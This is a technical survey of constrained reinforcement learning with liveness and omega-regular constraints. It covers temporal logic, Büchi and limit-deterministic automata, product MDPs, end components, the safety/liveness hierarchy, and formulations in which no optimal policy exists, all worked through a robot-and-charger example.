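# Liveness and omega-regular constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

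## Constrained decision processes, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, from numerical rewards. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs, such as energy used or time spent somewhere dangerous, below a fixed limit.

Assigning a cost to each breach works well for rules of the form "never do that", because a breach happens at a definite step. A rule that a robot must keep returning to its charger is harder to handle, because the robot could still return after any finite absence and breaks the rule only by staying away forever. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property and usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. To teach an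 agent such a rule, researchers combine a model of decisions, a logic for stating the rule, and an automaton that keeps track of it.

### Decision processes and their constraints

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. That probability depends only on the current state and action. A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions that results when the agent acts forever.

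A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it can depend on the whole history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a finite-memory policy also depends on one of finitely many memory values, such as "already visited the office". Any of these policies can be deterministic or randomize at each step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) also allows mixtures, where the agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run.

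The usual measure of success is the expected discounted return, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 0.37 times the weight of the same reward now.

In a constrained MDP, each step also has a cost cₜ, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most a limit d. Some papers write the objective as a cost too. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), for instance, minimizes one expected discounted cost under upper bounds on several others. In both versions, the limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed it on some runs.

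An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, but with a cost limit there may be none. Suppose a single state has two actions, "work", with reward 1 and cost 1, and "rest", with no reward or cost, and the limit is half the cost of always working. Always working breaks the limit and always resting earns nothing, but choosing by a fair coin toss at every step meets the limit exactly and earns half the reward of always working. There may also be no optimal deterministic policy when the number of steps is fixed, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out.

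When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves the problem. Its variables ρ(s, a), the occupancy measure, give the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are linear in ρ, and so are the constraints that the flow into each state match the flow out of it. The optimal ρ defines a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′. This policy is randomized and stationary, and a discounted constrained MDP never requires a more general one.

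### Stating the rule in temporal logic

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. Each state of the MDP carries a label, the set of basic facts true there, so every run produces an infinite sequence of labels for a formula to be true or false of. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), the logic has four temporal operators:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then.
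- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").

Only X and U are basic. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p.

Operators nest, and the order matters a great deal. GFc means that at every step a c is still to come, which amounts to c occurring infinitely often. FGc means that from some step onward c holds without a break. The running example from here on is a robot in a building with a forbidden zone, labelled b, and a charger, labelled c. It must never enter the zone and must return to the charger forever:

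G¬b ∧ GFc

A robot that parks on the charger and never leaves also satisfies this formula. If the designer wants the robot to leave and work between visits, either the reward must encourage this or the formula must require it.

Omega-regular properties are the sets of infinite sequences that finite automata can recognize. LTL can express many of them, but not all. For example, no LTL formula expresses the omega-regular property that p holds at every even-numbered step and may or may not hold at odd-numbered steps.

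### An automaton for the running example

A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton for infinite sequences. It reads one label at a time and moves between its states. An infinite run has no last state, so the automaton accepts a sequence if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

An automaton with three states, *away*, *home* and *trap*, is enough for G¬b ∧ GFc. It starts in *away*, and *home* is its only accepting state.

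| Current state | Label contains b | Label contains c but not b | Label contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| *away* | *trap* | *home* | *away* |
| *home* | *trap* | *home* | *away* |
| *trap* | *trap* | *trap* | *trap* |

If b ever occurs, the automaton enters *trap* and never returns to *home*, so it rejects. If b never occurs, it enters *home* exactly when it reads a c, so it visits *home* infinitely often exactly when c occurs infinitely often. The table thus captures both halves of the formula. The safety half is represented by *trap*, which the automaton cannot leave, so any finite sequence that reaches it is a bad prefix (one that already settles the violation). The charger half has no such state and requires only that the automaton return to *home* infinitely often.

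### The product of environment and automaton

Here is a small building for the robot. It starts in a loading bay. All moves are certain unless the table gives a probability.

| Place (label) | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Bay (none) | ramp | hall 0.9, zone 0.1 |
| Bay (none) | stairs | hall 0.8, store room 0.2 |
| Hall (none) | drive | charger |
| Hall (none) | wait | hall |
| Hall (none) | shortcut | charger 0.95, zone 0.05 |
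| Charger (c) | leave | hall |
| Charger (c) | stay | charger |
| Zone (b) | back | hall |
| Store room (none) | wait | store room |

Knowing where the robot stands does not tell anyone whether it has kept the rule, because it can drive out of the zone again and carry on. The product MDP repairs this by pairing each place with the automaton's current state. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, define it as follows: when the agent takes action a in the pair (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves from q by reading the label of s′. A pair is accepting if its automaton half is. (Some papers let the automaton read the label of the state the agent is leaving. That shifts everything by one step and changes nothing about what happens infinitely often.)

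Five places and three automaton states make 15 pairs, and the robot can reach seven of them: (bay, *away*), (hall, *away*), (charger, *home*), (store room, *away*), (zone, *trap*), (hall, *trap*) and (charger, *trap*). The robot can still satisfy the formula from (hall, *away*) but not from (hall, *trap*).

A stationary policy on the product is a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the automaton state as the memory. Voloshin and colleagues give the example of a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever. No cost function defined on locations alone can produce that behaviour, because the right direction in the corridor depends on which room the robot visited last. An engineer could add this memory by hand, but the automaton already provides it.

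### Why "eventually always" needs a guess

The automaton above is deterministic, meaning that the current state and label determine the next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The standard counterexample is FGy, "eventually y holds forever". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy FGy. If it reads y at every step, it must reach an accepting state after finitely many letters. If it then reads one letter without y, followed by y forever, the sequence still satisfies FGy, so it must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this interruption after each such visit produces a sequence that lacks y infinitely often and so violates FGy. Because the automaton is deterministic, its run on this sequence includes all those visits to accepting states, so it accepts the sequence, contradicting the assumption.

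There are two older ways around this. The first keeps the automaton deterministic but uses a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton, for example, has a list of pairs of sets, and accepts if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can recognize every omega-regular property, but the "only finitely often" clause is awkward to express as a reward. The second approach keeps the simple Büchi condition but allows nondeterminism, so the automaton may have several possible moves at once, and it accepts if at least one of its possible runs meets the condition.

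Unrestricted nondeterminism fails in an MDP because the agent must resolve each of the automaton's choices before it knows the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an automaton that accepts every sequence over the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before reading it, and a wrong guess makes the run reject. If a fair coin produces the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1, because every sequence satisfies the property. In the product of the MDP and the automaton, however, the agent has to make the guesses, and the probability that it guesses correctly forever is 0. In general, the product can understate the true probability but never overstate it. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP.

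Limit-deterministic Büchi automata fall between deterministic and fully nondeterministic Büchi automata. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced them, building on work by Moshe Vardi. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) defines them as Büchi automata with a set of states in which all acceptance happens, every move is deterministic, and a run that enters never leaves. Nondeterministic choices can occur only before a run enters this set, but that is enough to express every omega-regular property.

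*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a three-state automaton for FGy ("eventually always y"). The automaton starts in state 0 and can stay there whatever label it reads. It can also jump to state 1, the accepting state, without reading a label. It stays in state 1 as long as it reads y, and any other label sends it to state 2, a sink for failures. In the product of the environment and the automaton, the jump is an extra action for the agent that changes the automaton state but not the environment state.

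By jumping, the agent guesses that y will hold from now on. Suppose the robot crosses one yellow room on the way to another, where it can settle. If it jumps in the first room, the next step out of the yellow sends the automaton to the sink for good, although the robot's actual path may go on to satisfy FGy perfectly well. If it waits until it has settled, the guess is safe. Waiting longer than necessary does no harm either, but a robot that never jumps never reaches state 1, and the automaton does not accept. (The 2022 paper's formal definition puts the jumps in the deterministic part, which looks like a slip. The 2023 definition puts them before it, where the FGy automaton needs them.)

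Not every limit-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs. For example, a coin toss at the first step might decide whether the environment produces a or b forever after, where the property is "eventually always a, or eventually always b". An automaton that lets the agent wait for the toss before choosing which disjunct to track gives probability 1, but one that recognizes the same property and forces the choice at the outset gives ½. The standard constructions avoid this defect.

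Esparza and colleagues put the worst-case size of a limit-deterministic automaton at doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no translation can avoid that, though the running example has only three states. Hahn and colleagues point out a problem specific to learning, which is that the usual constructions can offer a very large number of jumps, and a wrong one is irreversible. An algorithm that knows the whole model can easily find the right jump by working backwards from the goal, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. Hahn and colleagues propose "slim" automata, which never offer more than two moves at a time and are still good for MDPs. Limit-deterministic automata remain in regular use, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts them after finding both Rabin and general Büchi automata troublesome for reinforcement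 learning.

### End components

Satisfaction depends on what happens infinitely often, so we need to know where a run can remain forever. It can do so in an end component, which is a set of states with a set of allowed actions in each. No allowed action can lead outside these states, and the allowed actions can take the agent from any of these states to any other. A maximal end component is not contained in any larger end component.

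The robot's product MDP has three maximal end components with any actions in them:

- (hall, *away*) and (charger, *home*), with the actions drive, wait, leave and stay. The shortcut is not allowed, because it can end in the zone.
- (store room, *away*), with the action wait.
- (zone, *trap*), (hall, *trap*) and (charger, *trap*), with every action, the shortcut included.

An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Only the hall-and-charger component does. The trap component is not accepting, even if the robot visits the charger infinitely often, because the automaton never returns to *home*.

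*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) calls an end component accepting only if every run that stays in it is accepting. The hall-and-charger component does not meet this definition, because the robot could wait in the hall forever. The discussion below uses the looser definition, also used by Voloshin and colleagues, which requires only that the agent be able to succeed within the component.

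### From satisfaction to reachability

In a finite product MDP, the highest probability of satisfying the Büchi condition equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

First, an agent that has reached an accepting end component can satisfy the condition with probability 1 by choosing uniformly at random among the allowed actions, which keep it inside the component. If the component has n states, then from each of them some path of at most n steps leads to the accepting state. Because there are finitely many states, the probability of reaching the accepting state within n steps is at least some fixed δ > 0 from any of them. The probability of not reaching it in k consecutive blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. So the agent reaches the accepting state with probability 1 and, by the same reasoning, returns to it infinitely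 often. The maximum probability of satisfying the condition is therefore at least the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

Second, no policy can do better, however much memory it uses. With probability 1, the state-action pairs that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component. If the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, then with probability 1 every state that this action can lead to also occurs infinitely often, so the set of pairs is closed. After some point the run uses only these pairs and keeps repeating them all, so each state in the set can be reached from every other without leaving it. If the run satisfies the condition, this end component contains an accepting state, so the run has reached an accepting end component.

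Finiteness matters in the second half. In an infinite MDP a run can drift outward forever and visit no state infinitely often.

The remaining problem is ordinary reachability. Let x(s) be the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component from product state s. Then x(s) = 1 inside such a component, and elsewhere x(s) is the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′), summed over next states s′. The correct values are the smallest non-negative solution to these equations, which may have others. For example, the only action in the store room leads back to the store room, so its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies, although the true value is 0. Linear programming finds the smallest solution in time polynomial in the size of the product.

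For the robot, the ramp gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 and the stairs give 0.8, so the maximum is 0.9. A probability-optimal policy takes the ramp, then moves between the hall and the charger without using the shortcut. The shortcut carries a 5% risk per trip, so a robot that takes it every time survives 100 trips with probability 0.6% and survives forever with probability 0.

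Wagner and colleagues organize the same reduction by shrinking each maximal end component to a single state. That state's actions are the exits from the component and a "stay" action that commits the agent to remaining there. They also note that the components depend only on which transitions have non-zero probability, not on how large those probabilities are. The robot would therefore still have to avoid the shortcut if its risk fell from 5% to one in a million, and would be allowed to take it only if the risk were exactly zero.

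All of this assumes that the table of probabilities is known. Without it, an observer can detect only one of the two ways of failing in this building. A robot that slides off the ramp enters b, which records the breach. A robot shut in the store room has never entered b, and its record so far is always compatible with a later return to the charger that would satisfy the requirement, so the observer needs the table to know that no return is possible.

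## Which violations can be seen after finitely many steps

The robot fails its task if it enters either the zone or the store room, but only entering the zone adds a b to the record. The rule is the first thing that determines whether a finite record can ever prove failure, and a few definitions classify rules on this basis.

### Bad prefixes and good prefixes

A bad prefix for a property is a finite sequence that makes the property false however the run continues, and a good prefix is one that makes it true. Any sequence containing a b is a bad prefix for G¬b, and any sequence that has reached g is a good prefix for Fg. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same holds for good prefixes.

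Leslie Lamport informally described safety in 1977 as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) restated liveness in terms of prefixes. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. It is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so any finite sequence can still be extended to satisfy it. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable step, but the good thing can be an endless series of events, such as the visits to the charger in GFc.

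Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a co-safety property as one whose complement is a safety property. Equivalently, every sequence that satisfies a co-safety property has a good prefix.

The classes overlap, and some properties are neither safety nor liveness. Fg is both a co-safety and a liveness property, since every finite prefix can be extended to reach g. The formula ¬b U g ("reach g, and avoid b until then") is co-safety but not liveness, because reaching b before the first g produces a bad prefix. It is not a safety property either, since a robot that never reaches b or g violates it without producing a bad prefix. Only the trivial property that every sequence satisfies is both safety and liveness.

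Adding or removing any finite number of steps at the start of a run never changes whether GFc is true. Alpern and Schneider call a satisfiable property absolute liveness if it stays true when any finite sequence is added to the front of a run. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is liveness but not absolute liveness, because a run with no requests or answers satisfies it, and adding one request to the front makes it false. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) restricts its learning method to absolute liveness because such properties suit an agent that never restarts.

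### Splitting a rule in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but one can also prove the result using only prefixes.

Let S be the set of sequences that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, because a sequence in P cannot have a bad prefix. S is a safety property, because any sequence outside S has a bad prefix for P, and all continuations of that prefix are also outside S. Let L be the set of sequences that are in P or outside S. Both S and L contain P, and any sequence in both must be in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If the finite sequence is not a bad prefix for P, some continuation is in P. If it is a bad prefix, every continuation is outside S.

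For G¬b ∧ GFc, any finite sequence without a b can continue with c forever, so the bad prefixes are exactly the finite sequences that contain a b. S is therefore G¬b, and L is GFc ∨ Fb. The Fb term is there because L includes every run that violates S. The split is not unique, because GFc is also a liveness property and has the same intersection with G¬b. Splitting the formula into its two conjuncts, G¬b and GFc, is therefore also correct.

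Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, make the split directly on a deterministic Büchi automaton. For the robot, both constructions first delete *trap*, the only state that cannot reach an accepting state. The safety construction then makes *away* and *home* both accepting, so the automaton rejects only when it reads a b, for which it has no move. The liveness construction instead keeps *home* accepting, adds a new accepting state that loops on every label, and sends the missing b moves there. The resulting automaton accepts if c recurs forever or if a b ever occurs, which is GFc ∨ Fb.

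Unlike safety properties, liveness properties are not closed under intersection. For example, suppose a robot has two rules, "never enter the zone, or else eventually keep the lamp on forever" and "never enter the zone, or else eventually keep the lamp off forever". After any finite history, the robot can still satisfy either rule on its own. It cannot satisfy both once it has entered the zone, so together they are equivalent to G¬b, "never enter the zone". Alpern and Schneider show that every property is an intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. A set of constraints may therefore have a bad prefix even if each constraint is a liveness property.

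### The wider hierarchy

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies properties more finely, by how many prefixes of a run must belong to a given set Φ of finite sequences. Safety requires all prefixes to belong to Φ, guarantee (the paper's name for co-safety) at least one, recurrence infinitely many, and persistence all but finitely many. Negation turns safety into guarantee and recurrence into persistence, and vice versa. Finitary properties are those that are both safety and guarantee properties, and reactivity properties are the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties.

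| Class | Example | What a finite record can settle in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | p ∧ Xp | success and failure, by a fixed step |
| Safety | G¬b | failure only |
| Guarantee | Fg | success only |
| Recurrence | GFc | neither |
| Persistence | FGy | neither |
| Reactivity | GFr → GFc | neither |

Familiar control tasks fall into several of these classes. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole on a cart as "always up" (safety), driving a car up a hill as "eventually at the goal" (guarantee), and swinging up a pendulum as "eventually always up" (persistence).

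The larger classes contain the smaller ones, so every safety property is also a recurrence property. To see this, let Φ be the set of prefixes that are not bad. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a run with infinitely many prefixes in Φ has all its prefixes in Φ. The conjunction of two recurrence properties is also a recurrence property, so G¬b ∧ GFc is one. Its Φ is the set of finite sequences that contain no b and end in c.

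*CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (Manna, 2009) likewise reduces two recurring goals, GFp ∧ GFq, to the single requirement that, infinitely often, q is true and p has occurred since the previous q. For a robot that walks between a coffee room (p) and an office (q), this means it must infinitely often arrive at the office having visited the coffee room since it was last in the office.

A property's place in this hierarchy does not determine whether it is a liveness property. GFc and G¬b ∧ GFc are both recurrence properties, but only GFc is a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli describe the two classifications as orthogonal "in some sense".

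The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, sorts 55 common specification patterns, collected by Dwyer and colleagues in 1998, by the narrowest class that fits each one. It lists 37 safety patterns, 12 recurrence, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee, 1 persistence and 2 Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee. None is finitary. About a third of the patterns therefore go beyond safety. This gives a rough idea of how many specifications used in practice a safety cost could cover, but the patterns are templates, and the count does not show how often engineers use each one.

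### A cost for the safety half

A safety property reduces to never reaching certain states. Kupferman and Vardi build an automaton that reads finite sequences and accepts exactly the bad prefixes. In the product of this automaton with the environment, a run violates the property if and only if it reaches one of the automaton's accepting states, so here accepting states mark failure. In the robot's automaton, *trap* already marks failure.

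The rule G¬b becomes an ordinary cost constraint if the step at which the product first enters *trap* has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it violates G¬b and 0 otherwise, so the expected undiscounted total equals the probability of violation. A limit of d = 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs may ever enter the zone. However, a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples still gets no general guarantee, even for safety.

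Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that detects every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. However, a monitor only needs to detect at least one bad prefix of every violating run, even if it does so late. For example, a single step without p violates G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), because q cannot be both true and false at the next step, but a monitor may detect this only after the next step. For most natural formulas, this weaker requirement reduces the automaton's size to a single exponential. The smaller automaton is nondeterministic, though, and making it deterministic for use in a product MDP can make it doubly exponential again. Late detection does not affect the undiscounted cost, because the run still incurs a cost of 1.

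With discounting, a violation at step t counts as γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.134, so if all violations happened at that step, a limit of 0.05 would allow 37% of runs to enter the zone. A violation that happened at step 500 in every run would count as less than 0.007.

The error can be as large as possible even without a long delay built into the environment. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, shuttles between hall and charger without pause, and takes the shortcut on a random 2% of its trips to the charger. Each trip then carries a risk of 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.001, and one trip there and back takes two steps. The expected discounted cost is

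0.001 · 0.99 / (1 − 0.999 · 0.99²) ≈ 0.047.

So the robot's discounted cost stays within a 5% limit, even though the robot will enter the zone with probability 1. For any one policy, the discounted cost approaches the violation probability as γ approaches 1. But no single γ below 1 brings the two close for every policy, because a robot can always use the shortcut more rarely.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) overrides an agent's risky actions with those of a safer backup policy. It avoids the problem by training the backup with a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe product state and replacing ordinary discounting with a form that gives all violating runs the same total penalty, whenever the violation happens. It also divides the total risk allowance ε between the steps. In an episode of T steps, each step can have ε/T, but on an endless run the allowances must shrink so that their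 sum stays within ε.

A designer can also discount the reward but not the cost. The total cost stays finite because it is at most 1 on every run. But reward and cost then don't share an occupancy measure, so the linear program for discounted constrained MDPs does not apply without changes.

### Whether only safety gives a cost

A limit on an expected total can express co-safety requirements as well as safety requirements. For example, if the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches g and 0 at all other times, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of satisfying Fg. "Reach g with probability at least 0.9" is then a lower limit on an expected total, and multiplying by −1 turns it into an upper limit on a cost.

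A violation of Fg cannot be seen after finitely many steps because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it can take the entire infinite run to establish that the agent never reaches the goal. An engineer who stops a test after 1,000 steps without seeing g has observed neither success nor failure, so the test gives only a lower bound on the probability of success.

With GFc, neither method works. Suppose there were non-negative step costs whose expected undiscounted total equalled the probability of violating GFc under every policy. A robot that waits in the hall forever violates GFc with certainty, so its expected total cost must be 1, and more than half of that must accrue within some finite number of steps, N. A second robot that waits in the hall for N steps and then shuttles to and from the charger forever also accumulates an expected cost of more than ½ in those N steps, but it satisfies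 GFc with certainty, so its expected total should be 0.

Non-negative rewards for success fail for a similar reason. A robot that shuttles forever must collect a total reward of 1, more than half of it within some N steps. A robot that shuttles for those N steps and then waits forever collects the same reward over those steps, but violates GFc. These arguments hold even if the cost or reward at each step depends on the whole history. Discounting does not help either. If step costs are bounded, a robot that waits long enough before shuttling has almost the same discounted total as one that waits forever, although their violation probabilities are 0 and 1.

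The narrower claim is therefore that safety gives a running cost equal to the violation probability, co-safety gives a running reward equal to the satisfaction probability, and GFc gives neither. There could still be a reward whose optimal policies are also the ones most likely to satisfy GFc, since such a reward would not have to equal the satisfaction probability for every policy.

### What a known model adds

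Whether a prefix is bad depends only on the formula. An observer who also knows the transition table can recognize more failures. In the robot's product MDP, no accepting end component is reachable from (store room, *away*) or from any of the three pairs with *trap*. These four pairs form the losing region. Once the robot enters it, the probability of satisfying the formula is 0 whatever the robot does next.

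A cost of 1 on first entering the losing region therefore applies to both the store room and the zone. The expected cost is 0.1 for a robot that takes the ramp and then avoids the shortcut, and 0.2 for one that takes the stairs. If both robots then keep returning to the charger, these are also their exact violation probabilities. Entering the store room now counts as a failure at a definite step, even though the robot's sequence of labels has no bad prefix.

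But suppose the robot takes the ramp and then waits in the hall forever. Its expected cost is still 0.1, but its violation probability is 1. The hall is part of an accepting end component, and however long the robot has waited, it can still drive to the charger on the next step. This failure cannot be detected from the transition table, because the environment allows the return and the robot never chooses it.

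In general, the violation probability is the probability of entering the losing region plus the probability of staying out of it while visiting accepting states only finitely often. The first part has a cost like the one for *trap*, but a violation of the second kind does not occur at any particular step. Limiting the probability of entering the losing region is therefore necessary but not sufficient for limiting the probability of violation. A reward for something other than recharging can give the agent an incentive to postpone recharging forever.

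An observer who knows both the policy and the table can detect postponement without watching a run. A fixed finite-memory policy leaves no choices in the product, so standard methods can compute the policy's satisfaction probability exactly. For "take the ramp, then always wait", the observer can compute that this probability is 0 before the robot moves. Detecting postponement is difficult only when the observer must judge from behaviour or the learner's policy is still changing.

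In some environments postponement is impossible. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses the term reactive safety for properties that become equivalent to safety properties given how the system and its environment interact. The robot's formula would be such a property if the hall had no "wait" action. From the hall, the robot would have to drive or take the shortcut, so every run that stayed out of the zone and the store room would reach the charger again and again. The formula would then be equivalent to "never enter the zone or the store room", and the cost for entering the losing region would be exact. The paper cites a method for checking whether a property has this form in a given game between system and environment. The method's worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

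### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Engineers can also replace GFc with a deadline. "Visit the charger within every 50 steps" is a safety property, because 50 steps in a row without a visit are a bad prefix. A counter that resets at each visit can monitor this property, with a cost of 1 applied the first time it reaches 50. Any run that always meets the deadline also satisfies GFc, but the converse is false because the gaps between visits can grow without bound.

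Wen and colleagues tried such counters on a 3-by-3 grid where two robots take turns to move. The controlled robot had to avoid collisions and visit either of two corners infinitely often. It earned a reward of 1 each time it moved to a cell diagonal to the other robot. The discount factor was 0.9, so no strategy could earn a discounted total of more than 10. The method first extracts a set of strategies that are certain to obey the rule, then learns the most rewarding one among them.

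| Rule for visiting the corners | Discounted reward | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often, no counter | 5.74 | 9.9 |
| Counter limit 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 |
| Counter limit 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 |
| Counter limit 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 |

Learning under the stricter rules earned more reward because of the extraction step. For a safety rule, one set can contain all the correct strategies, but the set extracted for the original rule left out some that were more rewarding. The rules themselves cannot explain the difference, since every strategy that keeps a deadline also visits the corners infinitely often. The table also shows that loosening the deadline from 4 to 20 made learning take about 28 times as long.

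Nothing in that game happens by chance, so the robot could guarantee each visit in time. In the robot's building, "drive" always reaches the charger, so after a successful start a deadline does not reduce the satisfaction probability either, though it rules out longer trips. A deadline can greatly reduce that probability when the return itself depends on chance.

Suppose that, whatever the agent does, it reaches the charger with probability 0.1 at each step. Then it visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1, and the average gap between visits is 10 steps. A given gap exceeds a 50-step deadline with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Because there are infinitely many gaps, the agent misses the deadline at some point with probability 1. It has an even chance of doing so within the first 134 gaps, or roughly 1,300 steps. A deadline of 100 steps only postpones the miss, because every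 gap still has a positive probability of exceeding it.

Every policy in this environment satisfies GFc with probability 1, but with the deadline, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. Maximizing this probability then favors no policy over another, and any limit on the violation probability below 100% is infeasible.

A deadline can still work in such an environment if the task ends. For 10,000 gaps, a deadline of 132 steps keeps the probability of ever missing it below 1%, since 10,000 · 0.9¹³² is about 0.009. Ten times as many gaps require a deadline only about 22 steps longer, but no fixed deadline is long enough for a run that never ends.

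## What a liveness constraint asks for, and when an optimal policy exists

The probability of violating GFc cannot be expressed as a sum of per-step costs, and adding a deadline can turn a constraint that every policy satisfies into one that every policy violates. A designer can avoid both problems by including the probability of satisfaction in the optimization problem alongside the reward. There are several ways to do this, and for some of them no optimal policy exists.

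### Four problem statements

Let R(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π, and let Pr_π(φ) be the probability that a run under π satisfies φ. Policies act in the product MDP, where φ becomes a Büchi condition.

The closest relative of an ordinary constrained MDP sets a threshold q for satisfaction:

maximize R(π) subject to Pr_π(φ) ≥ q.

In the robot's building, no policy that starts in the loading bay satisfies the constraint with probability above 0.9, so the problem has no solution for a higher q. With q = 0.85, the robot could take the stairs on half of its runs and still meet the constraint. It could also always take the ramp and then neglect the charger forever after one in every 18 successful starts.

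Voloshin and colleagues do without a threshold. They compare only the probability-optimal policies and look for the cheapest:

minimize J(π) + λ·g(π) over all π with the highest possible Pr_π(φ).

Here g(π) is the long-run average cost per step, J(π) is the total cost before the run settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and λ ≥ 0 sets the balance between them. Both expectations cover only the runs that satisfy φ, so low-cost runs that violate φ cannot lower them.

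One of their examples shows why they keep the rule separate from the cost. A packet can travel by two routes. On the first, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives safely. Only the second route can satisfy the rule "always be safe". To select that route using average costs alone, a designer could assign a recurring cost of R after delivery and S after theft. The first route's average cost is then R and the second's is pS + (1 − p)R, so the second is lower only if R > S, which means penalizing delivery more heavily than theft. Making the rule a constraint excludes the first route whatever the costs are.

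Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, require certainty:

maximize R(π) subject to Pr_π(φ) = 1.

This is the threshold problem with q = 1. The robot cannot meet the constraint from the bay, but it can from the hall.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks the two aims, so that the agent first maximizes Pr_π(φ) and only then the discounted reward. In the paper's example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each round. A dangling wire blocks the short way between two rooms. The robot can make a long detour or try to fix the wire, with a 1/5 chance of disabling itself. If it maximizes only discounted reward, it tries the repair, because shorter rounds make up for the risk. If patrolling forever takes priority, it makes the detour. When the highest satisfaction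 probability is 1, this problem is the same as Zeitler and colleagues' version.

The remaining formulation has no reward at all. It trades one recurrence condition against another:

maximize Pr_π(GFf) subject to Pr_π(GFf′) ≥ q.

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) poses this problem for any two omega-regular properties. The revised version, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, narrows the problem to the recurrence form above.

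### An agent that gains by postponing

An optimal policy may not exist, even in a simple example with two actions. The agent starts in a state where "stay" earns 1 and keeps it there, while "go" earns 0 and moves it to an accepting state, where it remains forever and earns nothing more. The constraint is to visit the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

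An agent that stays k times and then goes earns 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ᵏ)/0.1. An agent that goes with probability p at every step earns (1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

| Policy | Discounted reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0 | 1 |
| Go after 20 stays | 8.78 | 1 |
| Go after 50 stays | 9.95 | 1 |
| Go with probability 0.01 at each step | 9.08 | 1 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |

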